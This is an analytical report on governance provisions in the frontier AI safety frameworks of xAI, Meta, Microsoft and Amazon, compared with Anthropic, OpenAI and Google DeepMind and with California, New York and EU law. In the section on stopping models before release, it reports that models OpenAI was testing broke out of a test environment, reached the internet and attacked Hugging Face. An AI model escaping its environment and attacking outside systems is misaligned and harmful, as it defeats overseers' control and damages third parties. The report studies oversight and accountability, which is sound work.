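# Governance provisions missing from the safety frameworks of xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

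## What safety frameworks are and what their governance sections should contain

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or its developers losing the ability to direct it or shut it down. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the nonprofit evaluator that introduced the idea.

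Most frameworks follow the same steps. The company describes a capability it would regard as dangerous, called a capability threshold. Amazon, for example, has a threshold for models whose expert-level guidance would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, beyond what internet search and other existing tools already allow. The company then tests each new model, ideally with serious effort to bring out everything the model can do. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, and guarding its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). The company tests the model again, and someone decides whether to release it.

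Those are mostly rules about models, whereas governance provisions are rules about people and procedures, setting out who decides, approves, reports and checks. Without them, even a precise threshold may do little to constrain a company, because no specific person has to run the tests and anyone senior enough can rewrite the threshold the week before a launch. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the fuller frameworks recently published by five companies, including Meta and xAI, still sometimes lacked clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits.

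xAI (which makes the Grok models), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all came to these documents later than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. A comparison with those three is the natural test of what the four have written.

### The Seoul commitments and the texts that followed

The AI Seoul Summit led the later companies to commit to safety frameworks. On 21 May 2024, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit ("frontier" models are those at or beyond the most advanced level of the day). All seven companies are on the list, with Google DeepMind listed as Google. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

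AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a public database of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs. Five deal with risk: assessing it, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards, deciding what happens at a threshold, and improving at all of these. They include an apparently strong promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company cannot keep its risk below the threshold. The governance commitments are weaker. Paragraph VI commits companies to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" and to keep their internal accountability arrangements under review. Paragraph VIII has them explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the models, the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company could comply by explaining that no outsider does. A company that changes its approach must give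 its reasons publicly. The text does not mention employees who see their company break its own rules, and it does not require anyone's approval before a framework changes.

The commitments were voluntary, and only ten of the original sixteen signatories appear in METR's December 2025 list. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai do not. The deadline does seem to have prompted the companies covered here to publish. Meta released its first framework on 3 February 2025, and Microsoft and Amazon released theirs the same month. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explicitly traces its origin to the Seoul commitments, and Amazon describes its framework as consistent with them.

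Several of these documents have since changed a good deal. The table gives the latest text for each company.

| Company | Framework | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | unnumbered | 30 June 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2 | 7 April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | unnumbered, second edition | February 2026 |
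| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | unnumbered, first edition | February 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | first edition | 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0 | September 2025 |

Amazon's framework is by far the oldest of the four examined here and predates every legal duty described below. The Google DeepMind row shows Version 3.0, the one METR listed in December 2025. A newer edition may have replaced it, since the Future of Life Institute counts Google DeepMind among the companies that published or updated frameworks as the legal deadlines approached.

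OpenAI has two rows because it divides its framework between two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains the foundation. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as Microsoft's document, as an account of how its practices line up with new legal requirements. Anthropic divides its material similarly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, and separate documents cover legal requirements that go further than the policy or differ from it. A provision missing from either company's main document may therefore appear in a companion document, so a fair comparison has to check both.

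### The law catches up

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its framework requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All seven companies probably meet the revenue threshold, so whether the requirement applies to each depends on the computing threshold.

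The Act, as reproduced by METR, requires a covered company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Because the company must comply with its framework, a breach of its own policy is also a breach of state law, for which the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The company must also describe its internal governance practices and its use of third-party assessors, publish any material change with a justification within 30 days, and give staff an anonymous internal channel for certain safety concerns. It does not have to identify an officer in charge or hire an auditor.

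The European Union's rules cover governance in more detail. Among general-purpose models, the AI Act places the heaviest duties on those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

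The usual way to show compliance with the EU AI Act is the Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that includes a chapter on safety and security. Signatories to that chapter commit to assigning responsibility for severe risks at several levels, including board oversight, executive ownership, and assurance by internal or external auditors. They also commit to assessing at least every twelve months whether their framework is still adequate and whether they are following it, and to keeping a log of changes. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance with the Act in some other way.

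New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely resembles SB 53 and uses the same revenue threshold. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws. The laws are now changing the frameworks in turn. Microsoft's change log describes its February 2026 revision as an update following the EU Code, the RAISE Act and SB 53, and the company now runs its first screening test on any model that falls within the scope of such laws. xAI (2025) dated its previous framework 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and stated near the top that the framework complied with that law. In the June 2026 replacement,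 xAI (2026) dropped that statement from the introduction and cited the EU Code there instead.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* shows the influence of the Code, although Meta declined to sign it. Meta commits to updating the framework at least every twelve months, and also whenever it has reason to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, "has been materially undermined". The same two criteria appear in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample text for an imaginary developer based mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53. The sample also has sections on who is responsible for risk, resources, risk culture, record keeping, and when and how the framework itself changes. METR says it does not regard the sample as state of the art or as enough to reduce risk to an acceptable level. The sample gives a fair picture of what regulators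 expect, which is a lower standard than good practice.

### Drift

Much of the case for governance provisions rests on the worry that safety practices will drift, loosening gradually as small departures come to seem normal. For example, a company might skip a test under deadline pressure, and if nothing bad happens, the next team may treat the test as optional.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed on its policy page that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its safety policy had ended (Anthropic, 2026). The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The extension may well have been sensible, and a three-day delay is trivial, but a missed deadline followed by a looser one could also be an early sign that a company is weakening its commitments. Outsiders can judge which it was only because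 Anthropic checked its conduct against its policy and published the result. Governance provisions are meant to make such checks routine by giving someone the duty to notice departures from the policy and someone else the standing to object.

### Four provisions

Four provisions carry most of this load.

A **responsible officer** is a designated post whose holder is accountable for carrying out the framework. Anthropic's first policy created one under the title Responsible Scaling Officer. The role covers more than approving releases, because someone who only signs off launches has no duty to notice that the tests have slipped between them. Paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments and the EU Code both point towards such a provision, though a company could satisfy the Seoul wording by dividing the work among several teams with no one in charge overall.

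**Change approval** is a requirement that a stated person or body agree before the company alters its framework. This goes further than disclosure. SB 53 requires companies to publish and justify changes, and the EU Code requires them to log changes, but a company could meet both duties even if one executive rewrote a threshold alone. Approval is also stronger than review, since a reviewer may have no power to stop a change. Neither of the American laws specifies who must approve changes, and outside pressure is weakest for this provision.

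**Noncompliance reporting** is a channel through which staff can report that the company is not following its own framework. Most large companies have some way to report a faulty product or a security hole, and many have a general ethics line, but neither is quite suited to this purpose. An engineer who finds that a required evaluation never took place has no defective model to report, and perhaps no crime either, so the framework must state that staff can use the channel to report any breach of its commitments. Anonymity and protection from retaliation also matter, and reports should not go to the manager responsible for the breach.

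**Compliance review** is a check of whether the company followed its framework. If the company promised to test whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, the review checks whether it ran that test when it said it would, on the version it released, and then did what the result required. The Seoul text lists the risks of the models, the adequacy of the framework and adherence to the framework as separate things that outsiders might assess, but company texts often blur them. Specialists whom a company hires to attack its model are doing external review, meaning a check by people who do not work for the company, but they are reviewing the model and usually don't know whether the company followed the rest of its framework.

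### Four grades

Checking only whether a provision is present is too coarse for comparing these frameworks' provisions. METR's survey accurately finds an accountability element and an update policy in all twelve frameworks, but this doesn't distinguish the frameworks from one another, because a bare statement of intent counts as much as a detailed procedure.

A four-grade scale works better. A provision is absent if the text does not address the matter, and general if the company states an aim but assigns it to no one. It is assigned if the text identifies a post, step or channel, and independent if the company gives the task to someone outside the management chain that builds the model. The following example shows an invented commitment on compliance review written at each grade.

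| Grade | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Absent | "We test our models thoroughly before release." |
| General | "We review compliance with this framework." |
| Assigned | "Each year the Vice President for Model Development reviews compliance with this framework and records the findings." |
| Independent | "Each year the Chief Compliance Officer, who has no role in model development, reviews compliance with this framework and reports the findings to the board." |

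The absent wording is included because it is easily mistaken for a governance provision. It is a promise about models, and a company could keep it while ignoring half of its framework. The general wording addresses the right subject but makes no one responsible for the review. With the assigned wording, an employee or a regulator can ask a particular person for the findings, but that person also has launch dates to meet and would be reviewing their own department.

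The independent wording removes that conflict by moving the reviewer's job and reporting line. Changing the reviewer's title would not be enough if the findings still went no further than the head of model development.

A job title is enough for the assigned grade, without a person's name. Phrases such as "leadership" or "relevant teams" are not enough unless the text ties them to a definite step, such as sign-off before release. The scale also applies fairly easily to the other provisions. Independent change approval would need the consent of a body such as the board, and an independent reporting channel would end with someone who does not run model development. Independence here refers to a position in the company and does not guarantee competence or courage.

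The grades measure what companies have written, not what they do. Anthropic gave its staff a revised policy on reporting noncompliance in February 2026 but did not publish it until 24 March, so for several weeks outsiders could not have graded the revised policy. xAI's latest framework devotes only a few lines to its internal governance structures, which may be more elaborate than described. A grade can also overstate a company's governance, since a company can write an excellent provision for a post and leave the post vacant. A low grade means that employees, regulators and the public have little in writing to hold the company to.

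## Who is responsible for the framework and for release decisions

xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon name no individuals in their safety frameworks. This is no great loss, because people change jobs faster than companies revise documents, and a post such as Chief AI Officer outlasts its holder. A reference to "leadership" is much weaker, since several executives can each assume that one of the others is dealing with a problem.

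Outsiders can also lose track of what a role covers. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, had listed a Head of Preparedness among the company's senior roles, but by August outsiders could not tell from it whether the role still had the same duties.

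Microsoft and Amazon specify who approves releases much more clearly than who runs the framework year-round, and xAI assigns neither job.

### Running the framework

Meta has the fullest provision of the four. Its Chief AI Officer oversees the design, implementation and operation of the whole process of testing models and reducing their risks, and a Director of Alignment and Risk carries it out. The Director is responsible for risk assessments, framework updates, reports on the risks of models that Meta uses internally, and preparedness reports, which publicly describe how Meta tested a model and what safeguards it added.

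The Chief AI Officer must also ensure that the Director has enough staff, money and computing power for state-of-the-art work. A safety director cannot run serious tests without computing power, and Meta has placed the obligation on an executive who can supply it. Meta added both posts in the April 2026 edition and calls them "responsible decision-makers" in its change log.

xAI is a harder case. In its June 2026 framework, xAI describes "the approach of designating risk owners", who work to reduce identified risks and watch for critical incidents or imminent threats. It gives no job titles for these owners, and does not explain how many there are, who designates them or to whom they answer. A risk owner of this kind is not a responsible officer. Nobody outside the company can find out who the owner is, and an employee may not be able to either. The job is also too narrow. The owner of cyberattack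 risk, for example, would answer for that risk, which leaves nobody answering for the framework as a whole, including the yearly risk assessment that xAI promises for its frontier models.

xAI's December 2025 version came closer to assigning responsibility for the framework itself, because it also made risk owners responsible for periodic audits "to enforce framework implementation". xAI dropped that duty in June and moved the passage about risk owners from a section on governance to one on incident reporting.

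Only two sentences remain under the heading "Governance" in xAI's June text. Both closely match the opening of the equivalent section in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published a month earlier. Both companies say they maintain "internal governance structures and practices designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws", and both mention continuing legal and compliance reviews. Unlike xAI's section, OpenAI's also assigns responsibilities to two of its companies and refers readers to its *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides what.

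Microsoft and Amazon both run their frameworks through larger programmes. Microsoft's framework is part of its AI governance programme, for which certain Executive Officers are responsible. This identifies the function in charge but not the post. The only job title in the framework, Chief Responsible AI Officer, appears only as the reviewer of changes to it. The framework gives nobody the task of making sure that the routine work it promises gets done. That work includes screening models for early signs of dangerous capabilities during initial training, after it, after later refinement, before deployment, and then at least every six months. An engineer who noticed a missed six-month screening could infer that the governance programme should be told, but the framework doesn't say whom to contact.

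Microsoft has one rule that keeps a safety decision away from a model's developers. Internal experts independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside specialists for an evaluation. This is a sensible safeguard, because a team worried about its launch date has a reason to avoid testing that could delay it.

Amazon's framework is part of a company-wide Responsible AI Governance Program, which is meant to let the whole company see whether staff are following the framework. Amazon does not specify who runs the program. The clearest continuing duty in the framework falls on the team that developed the model, which applies the safeguards when the model crosses a capability threshold.

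### Approving a release

Meta's rules on approval are harder to follow than its division of labour. Meta first assesses how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, and the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign it a risk level of moderate or lower, high, or critical. That level determines which safeguards Meta must put in place before it can consider deployment. Once Meta has assessed the remaining risk, the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director decides whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. A separate passage on accountability makes the Director responsible for deployments, subject to the Chief AI Officer's approval.

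Read alone, the word "or" lets either the Chief AI Officer or the Director release a model. If the passage on accountability takes precedence, the Director can send a model back but cannot release it without the Chief AI Officer's approval. Meta probably intends the second reading, since the explicit approval requirement would otherwise have no effect. Under both readings, the Chief AI Officer can approve a release that the Director opposes. The Director has more influence earlier, because the two officers appear to assign the risk level jointly, and a Director who considers a model high-risk could refuse to agree to a lower rating. Meta does not explain what happens if they disagree.

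The reporting line weakens even this influence. The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director and so presumably has a large say in the Director's pay and prospects. The Chief AI Officer also leads model development. Fortune (2025) reported that Alexandr Wang, who held the post in August 2025, was leading a reorganisation of Meta's AI work and oversaw an operation with thousands of engineers and scientists. The Chief AI Officer may therefore have more to gain from a launch than any other executive, yet makes the final judgement on its safety and manages the person best placed to object.

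One advantage of this arrangement is that the head of model development can stop a launch directly, whereas a safety director with no connection to them might hear about problems late and struggle to get anything changed. It also leaves little doubt about who is to blame if Meta releases a dangerous model. But because the Director can be overruled by their own manager, they are in effect an adviser, despite the title the change log gives the post. Replacing "or" with "and" in the sentence on deployment would give the Director a veto.

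These details matter more than they would have in 2025. Meta's first framework prescribed "Stop" for a critical rating and "Do not release" for a high one. The 2026 edition changed these to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations", on condition that Meta confirms that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Whether they do is a matter of judgement, and these two officers now make that judgement. Outsiders can see some of the reasoning, since Meta promises to describe in each preparedness report the internal process that led to a recommendation to deploy. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new framework together with such a report on its Muse Spark model.

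Microsoft gives the final decision to the Executive Officers responsible for its AI governance programme "(or their delegates)". Microsoft does not define "Executive Officers", but the capital letters suggest the top executives whom listed American companies have to disclose. These officers receive the results of capability assessments done before and after the safeguards were added, along with a recommendation to deploy. Whoever makes the recommendation has to argue that the safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, that its marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers will be able to use it securely.

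The officers must also judge whether the recommendation came from a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do and to reduce its risks. This duty is unusual and valuable because the easiest way to get a reassuring result is to test a model half-heartedly. A model that fails a task on the first try may succeed with better tools or more attempts. But Microsoft does not specify who prepares the recommendation, so a reader cannot tell whose good faith the officers are judging.

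Microsoft does not limit whom officers can choose as delegates. An officer could hand the decision to an experienced deputy in the governance programme, but also to a vice president whose own team built the model. A junior delegate might also find it awkward to conclude that senior colleagues had not tested a model in good faith.

The provision still has value when an officer delegates approval. Large companies delegate most approvals, and an officer who does so ordinarily remains accountable for the decision. Someone must still approve each recommendation after receiving a specified set of documents, and an auditor could check that this happened. The main drawback is that the public cannot know whether the approver is independent of the model's developers. Microsoft could fix most of this by requiring a written record of each delegation and barring delegation to anyone who works on model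 development. OpenAI has the same weakness, since a similar clause lets its chief executive designate someone else.

Amazon specifies who receives warnings about a model but not who within senior leadership decides whether to release it. When a model exceeds a capability threshold, the team that ran the evaluation must report it to senior leadership, and the report goes to the senior vice president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviews the safeguards plan and approves the safeguards before deployment. It also reviews the results of tests on those safeguards "as part of a go/no-go decision".

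Senior leadership probably makes that decision as well, although Amazon does not say so explicitly, or say whether the three recipients are those leaders. If they are, the arrangement is better balanced than Meta's, because a security chief and a lawyer would share the decision with the executive whose team built the model. Otherwise, they may have no power beyond reading the report. The reporting duty also applies only when an evaluation exceeds a threshold. Amazon reviews every frontier model's evaluation results before launch, but a model that falls just short of the threshold, or one that the team tested poorly, would not trigger a special report to these three.

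xAI identifies no decision-maker at all. It commits to proceeding with a model only if it determines that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and it describes the evidence it will consider, including evaluations and attempts by human experts to make the model misbehave. According to xAI, the final decision also reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", but it does not specify whose judgement this is.

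The gap mattered less in December 2025, because xAI then had two numerical conditions for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions, and have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The honesty condition was not demanding, but anyone with the results could see whether a model had met it. xAI dropped both figures from the June 2026 framework. Like Meta, it moved from a fixed rule towards judgement, but Meta identified who makes that judgement.

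### Stopping a model before release

Some of the most important decisions come before anyone proposes a release. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No release had been proposed, so a release committee could not have prevented this. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's Astra model was its first to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

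Someone must have the authority to order such a pause. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a person they designate has it, because the *Preparedness Framework* reserves "all final decisions" to them. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, but it assigns only the deployment decision to its Executive Officers. Meta will continue developing a model with a critical rating only after safeguards have reduced the risk. The Chief AI Officer's general oversight presumably covers that decision, though Meta does not say so. xAI makes a similar promise and also does not say who decides. Amazon tests models during training but promises only to withhold deployment, so its framework would not require anyone to stop training a model that was already dangerous inside the company.

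### How the comparison companies divide the work

Anthropic gave one official a role in both managing its framework and deciding on releases. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the policy's implementation, approved training and deployment decisions, and settled unclear points of interpretation. The chief executive and the officer together made the final decision on whether a model could go ahead. The officer therefore had a formal say over releases, which Meta's Director lacks.

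Anthropic's officer was not independent either. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who, as chief science officer, also helped lead the research that produced the models. These details apply to an earlier version of the policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works with the leader of the safety organisation to oversee how the *Preparedness Framework* is designed, implemented and followed. The group reviews the evidence on each release the framework covers and recommends what to do, but the chief executive, or a designated person, makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI states that its leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

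The group's position is also fragile because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, so leadership can replace a persistent critic without dismissing anyone. The board's Safety and Security Committee is a stronger check because it can review decisions, which the board can then reverse. Meta and Amazon describe no such power outside the management chain for individual releases, but OpenAI's board does not have to approve a release before it happens.

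OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also assigns responsibility to legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance with the EU Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Naming legal entities helps a regulator that needs to know which company to pursue, but it helps staff less, because a person has to notice when a test is late. These arrangements may not last long, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

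Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" were to review and approve the response plan for a model that had reached a warning threshold. The framework gave as examples Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council was also to review the framework's implementation periodically. Version 3.0, published that September, allowed external deployment only if a governance body found the case for the model's safety adequate.

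A committee can bring in more points of view than one officer, and its members may find it easier to object together. But Google DeepMind introduced its list of bodies with "such as", which left it free to choose a different one. Periodic review by a council is also a weaker commitment than a duty to carry out the framework. On that duty, Google DeepMind is closer to Microsoft than to Anthropic, and Meta's provision is clearer than Google DeepMind's or Microsoft's.

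### What the law requires

SB 53 requires companies to describe their governance practices and how they use risk assessments and safeguards in deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It does not require them to identify who makes that decision. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and as much narrower than its predecessor. xAI's two sentences on governance closely follow the Act's wording, and may well satisfy the requirement on governance practices while giving readers almost no information.

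The EU Code is more demanding. It asks companies to allocate four responsibilities, adding support and monitoring of systemic risk management to oversight, ownership and assurance. The Code's risk owners are the managers whose work creates the risk, such as a head of research or a head of product. xAI's risk owners sound similar, but they have no titles, and ownership is only one of the four responsibilities.

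The Code requires at least one executive responsible for support and monitoring who is not also responsible for core business activities that may create systemic risk, such as research or product development. A chief risk officer would qualify, but Meta's Chief AI Officer would not, because that executive runs model development. Meta has not signed the Code. Amazon, Microsoft and xAI have signed it, but none of them identifies such an executive in its framework. Microsoft comes closest, with the officers who run its governance programme. Amazon has the strongest reason for the omission, because it published its framework five months before the Code appeared.

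### Grades

The table applies the four grades separately to running the framework and to approving releases. Anthropic's grades refer to version 2.2 of its policy, and Google DeepMind's to the two editions it published in 2025.

| Company | Running the framework | Approving a release | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | General | General | Nobody identified |
| Meta | Assigned | Assigned | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
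| Microsoft | General | Assigned | Executive Officers or their delegates |
| Amazon | General | Assigned | Senior leadership |
| Anthropic | Assigned | Assigned | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Assigned | Assigned | Chief executive or a designated person |
| Google DeepMind | General | Assigned | A governance body |

Amazon's grade for release approval is the most generous. "Senior leadership" would normally count as general, but Amazon ties the phrase to a definite step, the approval of safeguards before deployment. xAI is not graded absent because it promises to designate people and to make a determination before release.

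None of the seven reaches the independent grade in either column. Microsoft has the strongest case, because the officers in charge of its governance programme may well have no part in building models, but its framework does not guarantee this because it allows unrestricted delegation. OpenAI's board is independent of management, but its power is to overturn a release decision, which may come too late if the model's weights have already leaked or someone has already misused it.

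## Who must approve changes, and how changes are made public

Executives approve releases under rules that someone in the company can rewrite. When a model crosses a threshold, the company can hold the model back, add safeguards or move the threshold, and moving the threshold is usually the easiest option. Companies often have good reasons to move a threshold, since tests go out of date, new risks appear, and a capability that looked alarming in 2025 may be ordinary a year later. A company therefore needs a process for revising its framework that a team with a launch date cannot use to get its own model approved.

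Under Meta's first framework (Meta, 2025), changing the framework could be a step towards resuming work on a paused model. Meta would rate a model critical if the model would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario, meaning that the attack would not happen without it. Meta would then pause development and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and assess the model again, and the model's rating could drop to high. This is sensible, since an attacker who has learned how to grow a pathogen may still be unable to spread it. But Meta did not specify who had to approve the changes to the framework.

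### Five parts of change control

Change control has five parts. A review schedule requires the company to revisit the framework at fixed intervals, so that outdated rules do not survive through neglect. An approver must agree before the company changes the text. A stated reason helps outsiders judge whether a change follows from new evidence or from convenience. A public change log lists the changes in one place, so readers do not have to compare versions line by line. A publication deadline limits how long the company can work under rules that outsiders have not seen.

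Of the five parts, only approval can stop a bad change. The other four make it public, which helps only if someone outside the company is paying attention and the company cares what they think.

| Company | Review schedule | Approver | Stated reason | Change log | Deadline for publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | "Periodically" | None | None promised | None | None |
| Meta | At least every 12 months | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Promised | Yes | "Timely" |
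| Microsoft | At least every 12 months | None, but the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews | Not promised, but the log gives some | Yes | 30 days for material revisions |
| Amazon | At least annually | None | None promised | None | None |

Meta comes closest to having all five. It promises that both officers will confirm an updated framework before it is published. This is stronger than its rule on releases, where the word "or" leaves the Director's power in doubt. The Director could refuse to confirm a looser threshold, although the Chief AI Officer is the Director's manager. The Director is also responsible for preparing updates, so one of the two confirmations comes from the person who produced the change.

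Microsoft has its Chief Responsible AI Officer review "any updates to our practices" before adopting them. This wording is useful because it covers changes in practice that leave the framework's text unchanged. But Microsoft does not promise to act on the review, so it could adopt a new threshold over the officer's written objection without breaking its framework. Such an objection would probably carry weight inside the company, but the framework does not guarantee that. Microsoft is the only one of the four companies with a fixed deadline, though it applies to "material" revisions and Microsoft decides which ones are material.

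Amazon promises to revisit its framework at least annually and update it "as necessary", and also to update it after significant technological developments. A company can keep both promises without any public record by meeting and deciding that no change is necessary. Amazon's latest edition dates from February 2025, and outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon has reviewed it since. If it has, a dated public note recording that it reviewed the framework and made no changes would show this.

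xAI's commitment is the weakest. In its June 2026 edition, xAI says it will review the framework "periodically" and expects significant changes as its models become more capable. It mentions annual reviews in one passage, but these concern outside standards such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. xAI is willing to set yearly intervals elsewhere. It promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, and a yearly review of the goal that guides its security measures. It sets no interval for the document that contains those promises.

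### xAI's four versions

xAI has published four versions of its framework in about sixteen months, none with a change log. Anyone who wants to know what changed has to put the documents side by side.

| Date | Title | Numerical release thresholds | What xAI promised about changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Risk Management Framework (Draft) | Placeholders with example figures | A new version within three months, and publication of material changes to benchmarks or thresholds "within a reasonable period" |
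| 20 August 2025 | Risk Management Framework | Two | An intention to publish updates |
| 30 December 2025 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | The same two | An intention to publish updates |
| 30 June 2026 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | None | Periodic review |

The February 2025 draft applied only to models that xAI had not yet begun to develop. xAI listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, leaving each threshold blank but giving an example figure. The example for a test of practical virology was 15 per cent. On that test, expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, and the best models of January 2025 scored 35.4 per cent. Such a limit would have been demanding, because xAI wrote that its safeguards would be adequate only if a model's performance stayed within the thresholds.

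The promised update was due in May 2025, but the next version (xAI, 2025) was dated 20 August, about three months late. In it, xAI replaced the whole scheme. It dropped the blanks for the six tests and instead limited how often a model could answer a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. It also turned the example figure for dishonesty into an actual limit. Measuring how often a model answers restricted questions is arguably a better way to assess safeguards, because a model that knows a great deal can still be safe to release if it reliably refuses to share the dangerous parts. That may have been xAI's reason for the change, but it did not give one in the framework.

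The less visible changes in August all weakened xAI's commitments. In the draft, xAI said it would "immediately notify" law enforcement agencies if it learned of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event. The August version says only that it "may" notify them if it decides that this is warranted. xAI also replaced the rule that safeguards are adequate only within the stated thresholds with a promise to "balance various factors" in deployment decisions, and dropped its commitment to publish material changes to benchmarks and thresholds within a reasonable period. Each edit is a few words in a document several pages long, and few readers would find them without a change log.

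The December 2025 edition was stricter in some ways. xAI adopted SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, whereas the August version had focused on events with more than 100 deaths. Both versions used a figure of $1 billion for damage. xAI also promised to adapt the framework before launching major new capabilities and in response to incidents. As in August, it said it planned to add more thresholds tied to other tests.

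Six months later xAI removed its two thresholds, along with the names of the tests, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, the stated intention to publish updates, and the provisions on staff reports and adherence reviews. In the new text, xAI says it considers extra evidence when "analyzing whether a threshold has been reached" and reviews the "risk tiers" for each category of risk, but it sets out neither the thresholds nor the tiers. If they exist in internal documents, xAI can now change them without altering anything the public can see.

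xAI could have explained in a paragraph why it removed its only numerical release conditions. There are reasons to drop them, since the old honesty condition was lenient and a fixed test loses its value once developers train for it. The June edition is also better in some respects. It explains more fully how xAI analyses each risk, and it treats harmful manipulation as a separate category, which earlier versions did not. The Future of Life Institute found that recently updated frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also sometimes had no quantitative thresholds.

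### Meta's change from "Stop"

Meta recorded its most controversial change in the log at the end of its April 2026 edition. There, Meta quotes the old and new wording for each risk level, including the change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level, and says that all thresholds "now permit proceeding" if validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. A journalist or regulator can see from one paragraph that Meta has loosened a commitment.

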